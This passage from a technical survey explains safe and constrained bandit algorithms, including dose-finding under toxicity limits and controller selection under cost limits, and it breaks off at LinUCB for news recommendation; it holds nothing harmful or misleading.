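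Amani and colleagues were, as far as Chen and colleagues know, the first to use this pessimistic approach in linear bandits. In their version, the same unknown weights determine both benefit and harm, through a known conversion, and the learner never observes the harm directly. They assume that the weights have a known maximum size and that the set of possible actions is convex and includes zero in its interior, so sufficiently small doses are safe whatever the weights are. Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, gives random doses from this small region for a fixed number of rounds, then chooses optimistically within the range it has shown to be safe.

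The right length for the first phase depends on the safety gap, which is the distance between the limit and the harm of the best safe action. The gap is positive if something else restricts the dose first, such as a licensed maximum well below the toxic level. If the size of the gap is known, the learner can explore until the best action is certain to be in its safe range. The number of rounds this takes is proportional to 1/gap² and grows only logarithmically with the length of the trial. Regret over T rounds then grows as about √T, as it does without a safety limit.

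If the gap is zero, no amount of exploration is certain to bring the best dose inside the safe range. After exploring for T′ rounds, the learner's estimates are off by about 1/√T′, and it loses roughly that much in every later round. Leaving out constants, the total loss is

T′ + T/√T′,

which is smallest when T′ is proportional to T^(2/3). Regret then grows at the same rate. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. In dose-finding the gap will usually be zero, because more of the drug works better until toxicity stops the increase. The same slow rate applies if the learner doesn't know the gap. Amani and colleagues therefore suggest a variant that estimates the gap during exploration and stops once the estimate shows that it has explored enough. This variant did better in a simulation, but they give no separate regret bound for it.

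They left open whether a better method could improve on T^(2/3). *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) later described a modified algorithm with regret of about √T for the same setting, so the slower rate was due to Safe-LUCB's analysis or design rather than the problem itself.

Pacchiano and colleagues also reach √T, in a setting where the learner observes costs directly, and they need no separate exploration phase. When the best action x* lies outside the safe range, the learner can still take a mixture of x* and the safe action. The share of x* in this mixture can be at least

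(τ − c₀) / (τ − c₀ + w),

where w is twice the width of the cost range for x*. If the safe action is 0.3 below the limit and w is 0.1, the share is at least 75%. The mixture is less beneficial than x*, so the algorithm compensates by stretching its confidence range for reward. With enough stretching, the mixture's optimistic reward is at least the true reward of x*, and the usual argument for optimism works again. The resulting regret, leaving out logarithms, is about

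(1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) × d√T,

where rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1. The fraction measures how much the safety limit adds. Suppose the standard treatment has a reward of 0.6 and the limit is 0.3. If its cost is 0.1, the fraction is 0.4/0.2 = 2. If its cost is 0.28, the fraction is 20, because the learner has so little room to experiment. (One sentence in the paper has this relationship the wrong way round, but the theorem is clear.) When there are several limits, such as one for the liver and one for the heart, the smallest distance to any of them replaces τ − c₀.

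Some of this extra loss is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there is some problem on which its regret is at least the larger of

d√T / (8e²) and (1 − r₀) / (21(τ − c₀)²).

The second quantity quadruples when the distance between the safe action and the limit halves. If that distance is as small as about 1/√T, regret must grow in proportion to T, so the learner never gets close to the best safe policy. However, the constants are small. For 10,000 rounds and a safe reward of 0.5, the smallest distance the theorem covers is about 0.047, and the guaranteed loss with up to six features is about 11, while a learner that never left the safe action could lose up to 5,000. The theorem therefore shows how the difficulty grows, but it is not a useful forecast for a particular trial. It is also unknown whether the squared distance is the right rate, because the upper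 bound contains the distance unsquared.

### Allowing small violations

Chen and colleagues argue that the drawbacks of a strict limit often outweigh its benefits. Toxicity usually has no sharp threshold, so a dose slightly above the limit has almost the same effect as one slightly below it. The limit also applies to average harm, so some patients have bad reactions even at permitted doses.

Their algorithm, DOSLB, uses optimistic estimates of both benefit and harm. It keeps every action that could plausibly be safe, whereas LC-LUCB keeps only those that are safe under every plausible set of weights. If an action is too toxic, the results of trying it narrow the range of plausible harm, and the learner stops choosing it. DOSLB therefore needs no known safe action, but some patients receive doses whose toxicity exceeds the limit. Chen and colleagues add up these excesses without subtracting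 anything for patients who were below the limit, so cautious treatment of one patient can't offset an overdose for another.

No algorithm can keep both regret (lost benefit) and total violation (excess harm) very small. Suppose the limit on harm is 0.25 and the harm per unit of dose is either 0.45 or 0.55. The highest safe dose is then about 0.56 or 0.45, respectively. Any dose below the midpoint of these two doses is at least 0.05 too low if the harm rate is 0.45, and any dose above it is at least 0.05 too high if the rate is 0.55. The learner needs on the order of 100 patients to tell which rate is correct. If the two rates are closer together, each error is smaller but the learner needs more patients to distinguish them. For the hardest pair of rates, the errors over T patients add up to about √T, either as lost benefit or as excess harm.

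A pessimistic learner incurs this loss as regret, while DOSLB incurs it almost entirely as violations. DOSLB's regret grows only as log²T, but its total violation grows as about d√T. Most of that total comes from very small excesses. If a hospital tolerates any fixed margin above the limit, however narrow, the total excess beyond that margin also grows only as log²T. The advantage in regret requires a long trial, though. Ignoring constant factors, log²T is 85 and √T is 100 for 10,000 patients, and they are 191 and 1,000 for a million patients.

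In a simulation of 10,000 rounds, Chen and colleagues compared DOSLB with Safe-LTS, a pessimistic algorithm from *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (2019) that uses Thompson sampling for rewards. The best safe action earned a reward of 2 per round, and the safety limit was 0.5. Safe-LTS never exceeded the limit, but it lost more than 0.7 per round on average relative to that action, even though its actions averaged about 0.3 below the limit. DOSLB lost essentially nothing and exceeded the limit by an average of 0.08, or 16%. Whether 16% is acceptable depends on the harm. In simulations by Pacchiano and colleagues, another pessimistic method, LC-LUCB, respected the limit with lower regret than Safe-LTS, so strictly respecting the limit may sacrifice less reward than Chen and colleagues' comparison suggests.

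DOSLB works better when the choice is between a few separate drugs, because there is no exact dose to find. Both regret and violations then grow only logarithmically. *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (2022) develops this version, in which a drug that is both too toxic and less effective than the best safe one can be ruled out for either reason. No learner can solve this same problem under a strict limit on every action, so a clinic that compares separate drugs of unknown toxicity has to accept some violations or rely on the weaker protection of a random choice.

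Computing time was a serious obstacle to doubly optimistic methods. For each patient, the practical version of DOSLB solves (2d)^(U+1) optimisation problems, where d is the number of drugs and U is the number of unknown limits. With five drugs and three limits that is 10,000, and with ten drugs and five limits it is 64 million. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) replaces this search with random draws. It adds random noise to the estimated benefit weights and subtracts the same noise from the estimated harm weights. A draw that makes an action look more beneficial therefore makes it look less harmful, which gives the best safe action a reasonable chance of being chosen. The number of optimisation problems per patient then grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

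S-COLTS, one version of the method, keeps a strict limit by moving each chosen action towards a known safe action until its worst plausible harm is acceptable. R-COLTS, another version, assumes only that a safe action exists, and it allows violations of the limit. The table omits problem-specific factors and, except for DOSLB, logarithms. An entry of "None" holds with high probability.

| Method | What it needs at the start | Regret | Total violation |
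|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-LUCB (Amani and colleagues) | Small doses are safe | T^(2/3), or √T with a known positive gap | None |
| LC-LUCB (Pacchiano and colleagues) | A known safe action | d√T | None |
| S-COLTS (Gangrade and Saligrama) | A known safe action | √(d³T) | None |
| DOSLB (Chen and colleagues) | Some safe action exists | d² log²T | d√T |
| R-COLTS (Gangrade and Saligrama) | Some safe action exists | √(d³T) | √(d³T) |

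A control group can take the place of a known safe action. Das, Radji and colleagues (2026), in *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation*, consider trials in which each participant should do nearly as well as under a baseline policy. At least one action always meets this requirement, because the baseline is a mixture of actions and they can't all be worse than their average. But which action meets it isn't known in advance, so their algorithm allows a small expected number of violations, roughly proportional to d.

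### Limiting what happens to each patient

All of these methods control mean harm, so some patients still exceed the limit. Chen and colleagues relax the limit partly for this reason, while Dragazis and Pacchiano respond by limiting realised toxicity.

In their model, a patient has features X, such as blood pressure and kidney function, and the learner chooses a dose a between 0 and 1. The patient's toxicity is

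C = g(a) × (c(X) + ξ),

where c(X) is the mean toxicity of a full dose for a patient with those features, and ξ is random noise. The known function g describes how the effect increases with dose, from g(0) = 0 to g(1) = 1. The benefit has the same form. The factor g(a) multiplies the noise as well as the mean. In the main version of the model, c(X) and the mean benefit are weighted sums of the patient's features, with unknown weights.

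To turn their requirement, P(C ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ, into a rule for choosing doses, Dragazis and Pacchiano assume that large values of ξ are at least as rare as a standard bound for normal noise implies:

P(ξ ≥ z) ≤ exp(−z²/2κ²),

where κ is a known noise parameter. The right-hand side equals δ when z = κ√(2 ln(1/δ)). A dose is therefore safe enough if the patient would stay within the limit even with noise of that size:

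g(a) × (c(X) + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ.

An expected-cost limit would require only g(a) × c(X) ≤ τ. The extra term is a safety margin for random variation.

In this example, g(a) = a, the mean toxicity at full dose is 0.5, the noise parameter is 0.2, the toxicity limit is 0.5 and the tolerated failure chance is 5%. An expected-cost limit allows the full dose because its mean toxicity equals the limit, but if the noise is symmetric, half of the patients who receive it exceed the limit. Under the realised-cost condition, the margin is 0.2 × √(2 ln 20) = 0.49, and the highest permitted dose is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.49), or about 0.51. A patient with healthier kidneys and a mean toxicity of 0.2 at full dose could receive 0.5/(0.2 + 0.49), or about 0.72.

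This protection halves the first patient's benefit, because benefit is proportional to dose in this example. Part of the reduction comes from not knowing the shape of the noise. If the noise were normal with a standard deviation of 0.2, only about 0.7% of patients would exceed the limit at a dose of 0.51, well below the tolerated 5%. A designer who knew the noise had this distribution could allow a dose of 0.60 and still meet the 5% requirement.

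The 5% applies to each patient separately. In a trial of 100 similar patients, it permits about five to exceed the limit, and if each had a 5% chance, at least one almost certainly would. To keep the chance that any of the 100 will exceed the limit below 5%, the designer can set δ to 0.05% per patient, which lowers the dose to about 0.39. For 10,000 patients, the same requirement lowers it to about 0.34. The dose falls slowly because δ appears inside a logarithm. These figures assume that extreme reactions are as rare as in a normal distribution, so the real risk could be much higher if a few patients have an undetected allergy.

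### Learning the toxicity of a dose

The learner doesn't know c(X), so it uses the highest plausible value. For example, if its estimate for a patient were 0.5 ± 0.1, it would use 0.6, which lowers the maximum dose from 0.51 to 0.46. It gives the maximum dose if its optimistic estimate of the benefit is positive, and otherwise gives nothing. For the first patient it treats, it uses a known upper bound on mean toxicity. If that bound is 1, the maximum starting dose is 0.5/(1 + 0.49), or about 0.34.

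To estimate toxicity, the algorithm divides each observed C by g(a), which gives c(X) + ξ. The noise is then the same at every dose, so a tiny dose is as informative as a full one. In the earlier example of a safe linear bandit, by contrast, larger doses were more informative. A real blood test also has measurement error that doesn't shrink with the dose. If the error is 0.05 and the dose is 0.01, dividing by the dose turns it into an error of 5. A clinic with such measurements would learn much more slowly from small doses than in this model.

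If the model is right, regret with high probability is at most about

(1 + M/τ) × d√T,

leaving out constants and logarithms, where M is the known upper bound on the size of the mean benefit and the mean toxicity at full dose. The term M/τ comes from excess caution: if the learner overestimates toxicity by some amount, its dose is too low by at most that amount divided by τ. With M = 1, the formula matches the one for LC-LUCB when the safe action has no benefit and no cost. Controlling realised toxicity therefore doesn't make learning slower in this model.

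But the bound also doesn't depend on δ, because the ideal policy used for comparison has to meet the same limit. Reducing the tolerated chance from 5% to 0.05% lowers the best permitted dose from 0.51 to 0.39, and the resulting loss of benefit doesn't count as regret. A hospital that chooses δ has to weigh that loss separately.

Dragazis and Pacchiano extend the method to non-linear models of benefit and toxicity. The regret bound then depends on the eluder dimension, which roughly measures how long a learner can keep encountering contexts whose outcomes its earlier observations don't help it predict. This dimension can be very large for flexible models such as neural networks.

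### What the experiments tested

The violation rates given earlier come from simulations of 10,000 rounds, run with five random seeds, on artificial patients with 5 or 10 features. The new method's rates were far lower than those of the older method, which controls only expected cost. The older method did worst at the strictest limit, 0.1, and best at the loosest, 1.0. Dragazis and Pacchiano drew the patients' features and the toxicity weights in random directions, so on average about half of the artificial patients had a negative mean toxicity, which makes little sense for a drug. The gap between the methods could therefore be quite different in a real trial.

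They also tried a version that needs less computation. It gives a random half of the patients the cautious starting dose and follows the main algorithm for the rest. Its regret was similar, which fits the assumption that small doses are as informative as large ones. This result may not hold if measurement error is important.

A second experiment used NASA data on ageing lithium-ion batteries, since large, detailed patient datasets are hard to obtain. The electric current served as the dose, the change in voltage as the benefit and the temperature as the toxicity. A language model turned the previous five time steps into a context of 2,048 numbers. Dragazis and Pacchiano fitted a linear model to about half of the data, roughly 100,000 samples, and treated the fitted weights as the true ones when they tested the algorithm on the rest. They ran it with toxicity limits of 0.1 and 0.2 and reported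 its regret.

This experiment shows that the algorithm can run with large, realistic contexts in about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. It doesn't test whether battery temperature follows a linear model, because the experiment was designed so that it would. Controlling a battery is also not clearly a single decision, because current that heats it now leaves it warmer at the next step. The algorithm receives recent temperatures but doesn't account for how its choice affects later ones. Dosing would raise the same problem if a patient returned for more doses while earlier ones were still in the body. The experiments included no clinical data, and Dragazis and Pacchiano leave clinical testing to future work.

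### When giving nothing is harmful

Dragazis and Pacchiano say that their method, unlike earlier ones, needs no prior knowledge of a safe action. But their model assumes that g(0) = 0, so a zero dose has zero toxicity and is already known to be safe. This assumption is reasonable for a new painkiller whose side effects are the main concern. It is wrong if the limit should also cover harm from leaving an illness untreated.

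For a patient with a severe infection, for example, a zero dose of antibiotic may be the most dangerous choice. Harm would then fall as the dose increases from zero, and rise again once side effects outweigh the benefit. If an untreated patient's expected harm is 0.6 and the limit is 0.5, the zero dose that the method assumes is safe already violates the limit. The method would also start with small doses when it is most uncertain about toxicity, which could be too weak to control the infection. Counting cures as reward doesn't solve this, because the safety condition ignores reward.

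The standard treatment would be a better starting point for such patients, as in the approach of Pacchiano and colleagues. However, their method controls only mean harm. A limit on realised harm is harder to satisfy when starting from the standard treatment than from a zero dose, because toxicity at a standard dose varies from patient to patient, while a zero dose causes none. The hospital would need evidence that the standard treatment keeps each patient within the limit with probability 1 − δ. If no available option does so, no learning algorithm can meet the limit, and the hospital has to choose a different limit or accept a higher chance of exceeding it.

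## Choosing a controller under an average cost limit

A controller is a program that turns sensor readings into commands, often many times a second. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, study a supervisor that picks one ready-made controller before each run of a machine. Their test cases are a small drone and the heating and cooling of a building. The supervisor bases its choice on the conditions, such as the drone's payload or the day's weather forecast. The chosen controller operates for the whole run, and the supervisor then receives a loss, which measures poor performance, and a cost, such as how far the drone overshot its target height. The goal is to keep the loss low while holding the average cost within a limit.

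Within an episode, each command affects the situation in which the controller issues the next one. The supervisor doesn't have to model these effects. It makes one decision per episode, so its problem is a contextual bandit as long as one episode doesn't affect the next. However, it receives only a total for everything that went wrong during an episode. If a building's discomfort comes to ten kelvin-hours, the rooms may have been one degree too cold for ten hours or ten degrees too cold for one. If the second case is worse, the designer has to define the cost so that it counts for more. The supervisor also can't switch controllers during an episode.

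### Budgets that end the process

The theory behind this task began with work on budgets. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) takes its name from the problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. In its model, each action brings a reward and uses up some of one or more resources. The learner does not know the average reward or resource use of any action in advance, and the process stops when the total use of any resource exceeds its budget.

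With a budget, the best policy is often a mixture of actions. Suppose a machine has two controllers that each earn a reward of 1 per run. One uses a unit of fuel per run and the other uses a unit of battery charge, and the machine has 100 units of each. Either controller alone earns 100 before its resource runs out, while alternating between them earns 200. The learner therefore has to search over mixtures, which far outnumber single actions.

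One of their algorithms gives each resource a price and raises the price of resources that it is using up quickly. It then picks the action with the highest estimated reward relative to the total price of the resources it uses. Like DOSLB in dose-finding, it is optimistic about both rewards and costs. Optimism is reasonable here because trying a wasteful action uses up some of the budget but doesn't break a limit.

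With K actions, a smallest budget B and a best achievable total reward OPT, regret is about

√(K × OPT) + OPT × √(K/B),

leaving out logarithms, and no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. For six actions and an OPT of 10,000, the second term is about 775 if the budget is 1,000 and about 2,450 if it is 100. A learner with a small budget spends a larger share of it on finding out what the actions do.

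Agrawal and Devanur (2015), in *Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks*, added contexts. They assume that rewards and resource use are both linear in d known features, and their regret bound of about (OPT/B + 1) × d√T doesn't depend on the number of actions. But the bound holds only for budgets above d × T^(3/4). With ten features and 10,000 rounds, that is 10,000 units, which could never run out because a round uses at most one unit. With a million rounds, the budget must average about 0.32 units per round.

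A process can stop only if doing nothing is acceptable. An advertiser can stop showing ads when the money runs out, but a building still needs heating in January even if a cold autumn has used up its yearly allowance of discomfort. In such cases the learner has to continue, and theorists measure how far it goes over the limit. *Contextual Bandits with Packing and Covering Constraints* (Slivkins, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2022) covers both cases. It also allows requirements to use at least a certain amount of something. A learner usually hasn't met such a requirement at the start, so stopping at the first violation would make no sense.

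### From predictions to probabilities

Slivkins and colleagues build on SquareCB, the bandit algorithm that chooses actions from a prediction model. SquareCB works with any "online regression oracle", meaning a method that predicts the outcome of each action in the current context and updates itself after each observation. Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, turn the predictions into probabilities by a rule called inverse gap weighting. If ŷ_a is the predicted loss of action a, every action except the best-looking one has probability

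p_a = 1 / [K + γ(ŷ_a − ŷ_best)],

and the best-looking action gets the rest. Here γ is a setting that controls exploration, unrelated to the discount factor in earlier sections. Suppose three controllers have predicted losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and γ is 100. The supervisor picks the second controller with probability 7.7%, the third with 3.0% and the first with 89.3%. At γ = 1,000, the first controller's share rises to 98.7%.

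The rule works because of an inequality that holds whatever the true losses are. In the form that Pandit and colleagues use, the expected extra loss in a round, compared with the best action, is at most

2K/γ + (γ/4) × (expected squared prediction error).

The expectation is over the learner's possible actions, weighted by their probabilities. If bad predictions cause a large loss, the learner is therefore likely to take an action that exposes the error, and the regression can correct it. Over T rounds with a total squared error of E, the bound is 2KT/γ + γE/4. Choosing γ in proportion to √(KT/E) balances the two terms and gives regret of about √(KTE). For many prediction models, E grows only logarithmically with T.

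*Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021) gives the bound for a model that can't represent the true average loss exactly. With K controllers and T episodes, a typical error of ε adds about ε√K × T to the bound. For six controllers and an error of 0.01, this adds about 0.024 per episode, and more data doesn't reduce it.

### Putting a price on cost

To respect a limit, the learner can add the cost to the loss at a price λ, which mathematicians call a Lagrange multiplier. It then applies SquareCB to the predicted value of

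loss + λ × cost.

Suppose a fast controller has a loss of 0.1 and a cost of 0.5, a gentle one has a loss of 0.3 and a cost of 0.1, and the limit on average cost is 0.3. The best policy within the limit uses each controller half the time, for an average loss of 0.2. Now suppose the learner scores each controller by its loss plus a weight times its cost, where lower is better. The fast controller scores better when the weight is below 0.5, and the gentle one scores better when it is above 0.5. The right weight is 0.5, because both controllers then score 0.35 and the learner can mix them without worsening its score.

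Slivkins and colleagues find the price through a repeated game between two algorithms. SquareCB chooses actions to get the best priced score, and a second algorithm shifts the price towards whichever resource SquareCB is overusing. If both have low regret, their average choices approach the best policy within the limits. The changing price is part of SquareCB's context, but SquareCB's guarantee still holds because Foster and Rakhlin prove it for any sequence of contexts.

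Regret and violation are then both about √T, as long as the budget grows in proportion to T and some policy stays below every limit by a known margin. Without that margin, the bound is about T^(3/4). For a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(3/4) is about 32,000.

A simpler version of the price update, which Pandit and colleagues use as a baseline, is

λ_next = max(λ + η × (estimated cost − limit), 0),

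where η is a step size. The price rises after a round above the limit and falls after one below it.

*A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (Sarkar and Sinha, 2026) replaces the second algorithm with a "virtual queue", a running total of cost above the limit minus any slack from rounds below it. The penalty on cost increases with the queue's length. This method also handles contexts that arrive in any order, whereas the method of Slivkins and colleagues requires contexts drawn independently from one distribution.

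The order of contexts matters because of what Slivkins and colleagues call the "spend or save" dilemma. Suppose a learner has 1,000 rounds and a budget for acting in 500 of them. Acting earns 0.5 in each of the first 500 rounds. In the last 500, acting earns either 1 every time or nothing, and the learner can't tell which in advance. If the learner spends its whole budget early, it earns 250, which is 250 less than it could have earned by saving if the later rounds earn 1, but if it saves the whole budget, it may earn nothing. However it divides the budget, its regret is at least 125 in one of the two cases, and this regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

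In their main result, Sarkar and Sinha avoid the dilemma by comparing the learner with a policy that must respect the limit in every round, and so can't save unused allowance for later. Regret and violation are then both about T^(3/4). Their other result, for a total budget B, has regret of only about √T, but the learner's total use can reach about B × log T. Over a million rounds, that is about 14 times the budget, ignoring constants and a smaller term.

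### How slack cancels violations

The queue and the multiplier both keep a signed total, in which a round below the limit makes up for a round above it. Suppose a supervisor alternates between the fast and the gentle controller for 1,000 episodes. Costs alternate between 0.5 and 0.1, and the limit is 0.3. The signed violation is

500 × 0.2 − 500 × 0.2 = 0,

although half of the episodes exceed the limit. The one-sided violation counts only the excess:

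500 × 0.2 = 100.

The signed total is the right measure for quantities that add up, such as a yearly energy bill, but a poor measure of safety, because flying a drone low today doesn't undo yesterday's collision with the ceiling. Pandit and colleagues therefore bound the one-sided total, which they call "cancellation-free". They apply the same idea to regret. A supervisor that always used the fast controller would have a loss 0.1 lower per episode than the best policy within the limit, and this negative regret could offset the regret from poor choices elsewhere.

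The one-sided violation measure still allows some cancellation because it uses the policy's expected cost in each round, averaged over contexts and the supervisor's random choice. A supervisor that tosses a coin between the two controllers before each episode has an expected cost of 0.3, so its one-sided violation is zero. The drone would still exceed 0.3 in about half of its flights, as it did when the controllers alternated. The measure mainly rules out long periods above the limit that are offset by later periods below it.

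A stricter approach counts each controller's excess separately. The coin toss would then average a violation of 0.1 per episode, so only the gentle controller would be acceptable, and the loss would rise from 0.2 to 0.3. Sarkar and Sinha take this approach in one of their results, with regret and violation of about √T, but they compare the learner only with policies that never use an action whose cost exceeds the limit.

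*Replicable Constrained Bandits* (Bollini, Genalti and colleagues, 2026) calls a limit "soft" if the learner has to keep the one-sided total small, and "hard" if it has to respect the limit in every round with high probability. The limit in the controller task is soft, whereas the dose-finding methods that start from a known safe action treat the limit as hard.

### Setting the price afresh in each round

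The algorithm of Pandit and colleagues keeps SquareCB and changes how the learner sets the price. In each round:

1. It works out the estimated average cost of the policy that SquareCB would use at a price of zero. If this is within the limit, it uses that policy.
2. Otherwise, it looks for the lowest price that brings the estimated cost down to the limit.
3. If even the highest allowed price is too low, it uses that price.

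They call the result a "rectified weight". A higher penalty on cost never raises the estimated cost, so the algorithm can find the right penalty by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

In the example with two controllers and γ = 100, a price of zero gives the gentle controller a probability of 4.5% and an estimated cost of 0.48. At a price of 0.5, each controller has a probability of 50% and the estimated cost is exactly 0.3. If the limit were 0.2, the price would be 0.55. With three or more controllers, the estimated cost can jump past the limit at a price where two of them tie. The algorithm then mixes the policies on either side of the jump so that the estimated cost equals the limit.

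This price depends only on current predictions, so past slack has no effect on it. A multiplier that starts at zero rises only after violations. With a step size of 0.01, each unit of excess cost raises the multiplier by 0.01, so even a supervisor with perfect predictions from the start exceeds the limit by a total of 50 before the multiplier reaches the correct value of 0.5. A larger step size shortens this period but makes the multiplier fluctuate more afterwards.

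The regret bound is about √(KTE)/s, where E is now the total squared error of the loss model or the cost model, whichever is larger. The Slater margin, s, is how far below the limit some policy can keep the average cost. In the example, the gentle controller has a cost of 0.1 and the limit is 0.3, so s is 0.2. The distance between a known safe dose and the toxicity limit played a similar role in dose-finding.

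The margin s limits how large the right weight on cost (the Lagrange multiplier) can be. Switching from the best policy within the limit to the safest one raises the loss by at most 1, since losses lie between 0 and 1. If the limit affects the choice, the switch also lowers the cost by at least s. The right weight is therefore at most 1/s. Pandit and colleagues set the highest allowed weight to 2/s, which leaves room above the right one. When s is small, the algorithm has to allow for very large weights and explore more, so its regret bound grows.

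The bound on one-sided violation is about √(KTE) and doesn't grow as the margin shrinks. The learner needs s in advance, or at least a price that is certainly high enough, but it doesn't need to be told which policy achieves the margin.

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. Its last three rows also leave out the number of actions and the prediction error. The row for Slivkins and colleagues assumes a budget proportional to T.

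| Method | When the budget is spent | Contexts | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badanidiyuru and colleagues | Stops | None | √(K × OPT) + OPT√(K/B) | None |
| Agrawal and Devanur | Stops | Independent draws | (OPT/B + 1) × d√T | None |
| Slivkins and colleagues | Continues | Independent draws | √T/s | √T/s, signed |
| Sarkar and Sinha (main result) | Continues | Any order | T^(3/4) | T^(3/4), signed |
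| Pandit and colleagues | Continues | Independent draws | √T/s | √T, one-sided |

Pandit and colleagues note that Sarkar and Sinha independently bounded the one-sided violation in a paper revised in October 2026, but did not give a one-sided bound on regret.

### A limit in every context

As in the clinic, an average limit allows high costs in some contexts if low costs in others, such as calm days, offset them. Pandit and colleagues also give a version that applies the limit in every context. It sets the penalty on cost using the estimated cost in the current context, and the rest of the algorithm is unchanged.

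The bounds grow at the same rates, but the comparison is now with the best policy under this stricter limit. This version needs a policy that stays below the limit by s in every context, such as a cautious fallback controller that is safe in any weather. Contexts can arrive in any order, and the supervisor doesn't need to know how common each one is. In the average version, the supervisor needs these frequencies to compute a policy's average cost over all contexts before using it.

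### Why the total keeps growing

A total violation that grows as √T is "sublinear", so its average per episode shrinks towards zero, as with regret. Leaving out constants, the total is 100 after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million, so the average falls from 0.01 to 0.001 even though the total grows tenfold. The bound also doesn't restrict how many episodes exceed the limit, or by how much. A total of 1,000 could be an excess of 0.001 in each of a million episodes, or of 0.2 in just 5,000. Those 5,000 could all come at the start.

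The algorithm will sometimes violate the limit because, whenever the limit affects its choice, it sets the estimated cost exactly at the limit, without a safety margin. If it has underestimated the cost, the true cost is too high. Better predictions make these errors smaller, but some will still be underestimates. The dose-finding methods avoid this by using the highest plausible cost instead of the estimate, but they need confidence sets, which a general regression method doesn't provide.

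Slivkins and colleagues show that a learner can sometimes eliminate the signed total violation by working with a budget slightly below the real one. Regret grows at the same rate as before if the budget is large and the Slater margin doesn't shrink. Individual rounds can still exceed the limit, because slack in other rounds offsets the excess.

### The quadrotor and the building

The first experiment simulates a quadrotor drone that moves in two dimensions. In each episode, the supervisor sees the drone's starting state and payload, drawn from 600 possibilities, and chooses one of six controllers. The controller must bring the drone to a height of one metre while random forces push it. Fast controllers track the target better than slow ones but overshoot it more. The loss is the tracking error, and the cost is the overshoot, which is limited to an average of 1.75 cm.

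In the second experiment, the supervisor receives the weather forecast for one of 180 days and chooses one of eight thermostat schedules for a simulated one-zone building. The loss is energy use. The cost is discomfort, measured in kelvin-hours outside 21 to 25.5 °C, and its average must not exceed 10 per day. A supervisor that ignored comfort would average about 35 kelvin-hours per day.

Pandit and colleagues compared their method with a multiplier method and with the virtual queue of Sarkar and Sinha. They tuned all three on separate runs, then ran each ten times, for 200,000 episodes with the quadrotor and 50,000 with the building. Their method's one-sided violation was 6 to 9 times lower than the baselines'.

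Regret on the quadrotor was 57 for the new method, 88 for the virtual queue and 94 for the multiplier. These differences are small in practice, since the best policy within the limit has a total loss of about 25,000 over the run and every method's regret is below 0.4% of that. On the building, the three methods had similar regret at first, and the new method had the lowest from about episode 7,000. The new method's main benefit is therefore that it reduces violations.

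The baselines' penalty weights start at zero, so these methods exceed the limit early on. On the quadrotor, they took about 10,000 episodes to settle, and more than half of their violation occurred in this period. The new method settled within 1,000 episodes. Later, the baselines' penalty weights varied about three times as much as the new method's, and the baselines' policies crossed the limit about four times as often on the quadrotor and nine times as often on the building.

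The comparison favours the new method in two ways. The baselines were designed to control the signed total, but the experiment measured the one-sided total. The new method also used the exact distribution of starting states and days, which the multiplier method doesn't use in the version Pandit and colleagues list. Some of the difference may come from this extra information.

The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem, because the theorem's constants are large. On the theory's scale from 0 to 1, one unit is about 20 cm of overshoot. For the quadrotor run, the theorem's bound on total violation is about 20,000 units, even if predictions are perfect and the bound only has to hold with 75% probability. A policy that ignored the limit would overshoot by about 2 cm on average, for a total of only about 2,500 units.

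Further runs of 20,000 episodes tested other limits without retuning the method. The safest choice of controllers overshoots by about 0.44 cm on average, so a limit of 0.5 cm leaves a margin of only 0.06 cm. At this limit, the highest allowed penalty weight was about 700, compared with 30 in the main experiment. Regret was 104, compared with 2 for a limit of 2 cm, and the best achievable loss rose from 0.116 to 0.292. At the end of the run, the average overshoot was still only within 0.05 cm of the limit.

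Pandit and colleagues also varied the highest allowed price. At 0.1, which is below the right price, the building's discomfort stayed near 29 kelvin-hours a day, almost three times the limit. Any setting from 5 to 100 kept costs close to the limit in both experiments, though 100 slightly increased the building's energy use. So a designer doesn't need an exact value for the Slater margin, but overestimating it by a large factor could make the limit ineffective. In the main experiments, Pandit and colleagues calculated the margin from the controllers' true costs, which a real supervisor wouldn't know at the start. With a limit of 1.75 cm, the quadrotor's average overshoot was 1.755 cm after 20,000 episodes, so a method that works well can still end slightly above the limit.

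The building experiment also removes the effect of one day's schedule on the next, because the simulation starts each day with a random indoor thermal state, which the supervisor doesn't see. In a real building, the walls are still cold the morning after a night of energy saving, so yesterday's schedule affects today's discomfort. The average cost of a schedule would then depend on the supervisor's earlier choices, and no fixed function of the weather forecast could describe it. Adding the indoor temperature to the context would improve the predictions but, as with the batteries, the supervisor would still ignore how its choice affects later days. Pandit and colleagues leave the extension to sequential reinforcement learning for future work.

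## Choosing news articles without doing worse than the current system

When a news website picks one headline for each visitor, each choice is close to a true single decision, because one visitor's click doesn't change who arrives next. The owner mainly worries that an experimental system will get fewer clicks than the current one, so the usual safety limit is a baseline limit rather than a cap on toxicity or overshoot.

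### Yahoo's front page

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, studied the most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page. Human editors refreshed a pool of articles every hour, and the panel highlighted one article for each visitor. The context describes the visitor, the action is the article shown, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues condensed more than 1,000 facts about each visitor, such as age group, location and past reading, into six numbers. Five measure how closely the visitor resembles each of five typical groups of readers, and the sixth is a constant.

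Their algorithm, LinUCB, shows the article with the highest score:

score(a) = θ̂_a·x + β√(xᵀA_a⁻¹x).

Here x is the six numbers that describe the visitor, and θ̂_a is a regression estimate of how they affect clicks on article a. The matrix A_a is the identity matrix plus the sum of xxᵀ over the visitors who have already seen the article, and β sets the amount of exploration. The first term is the predicted click rate, and the second is a bonus for uncertainty.

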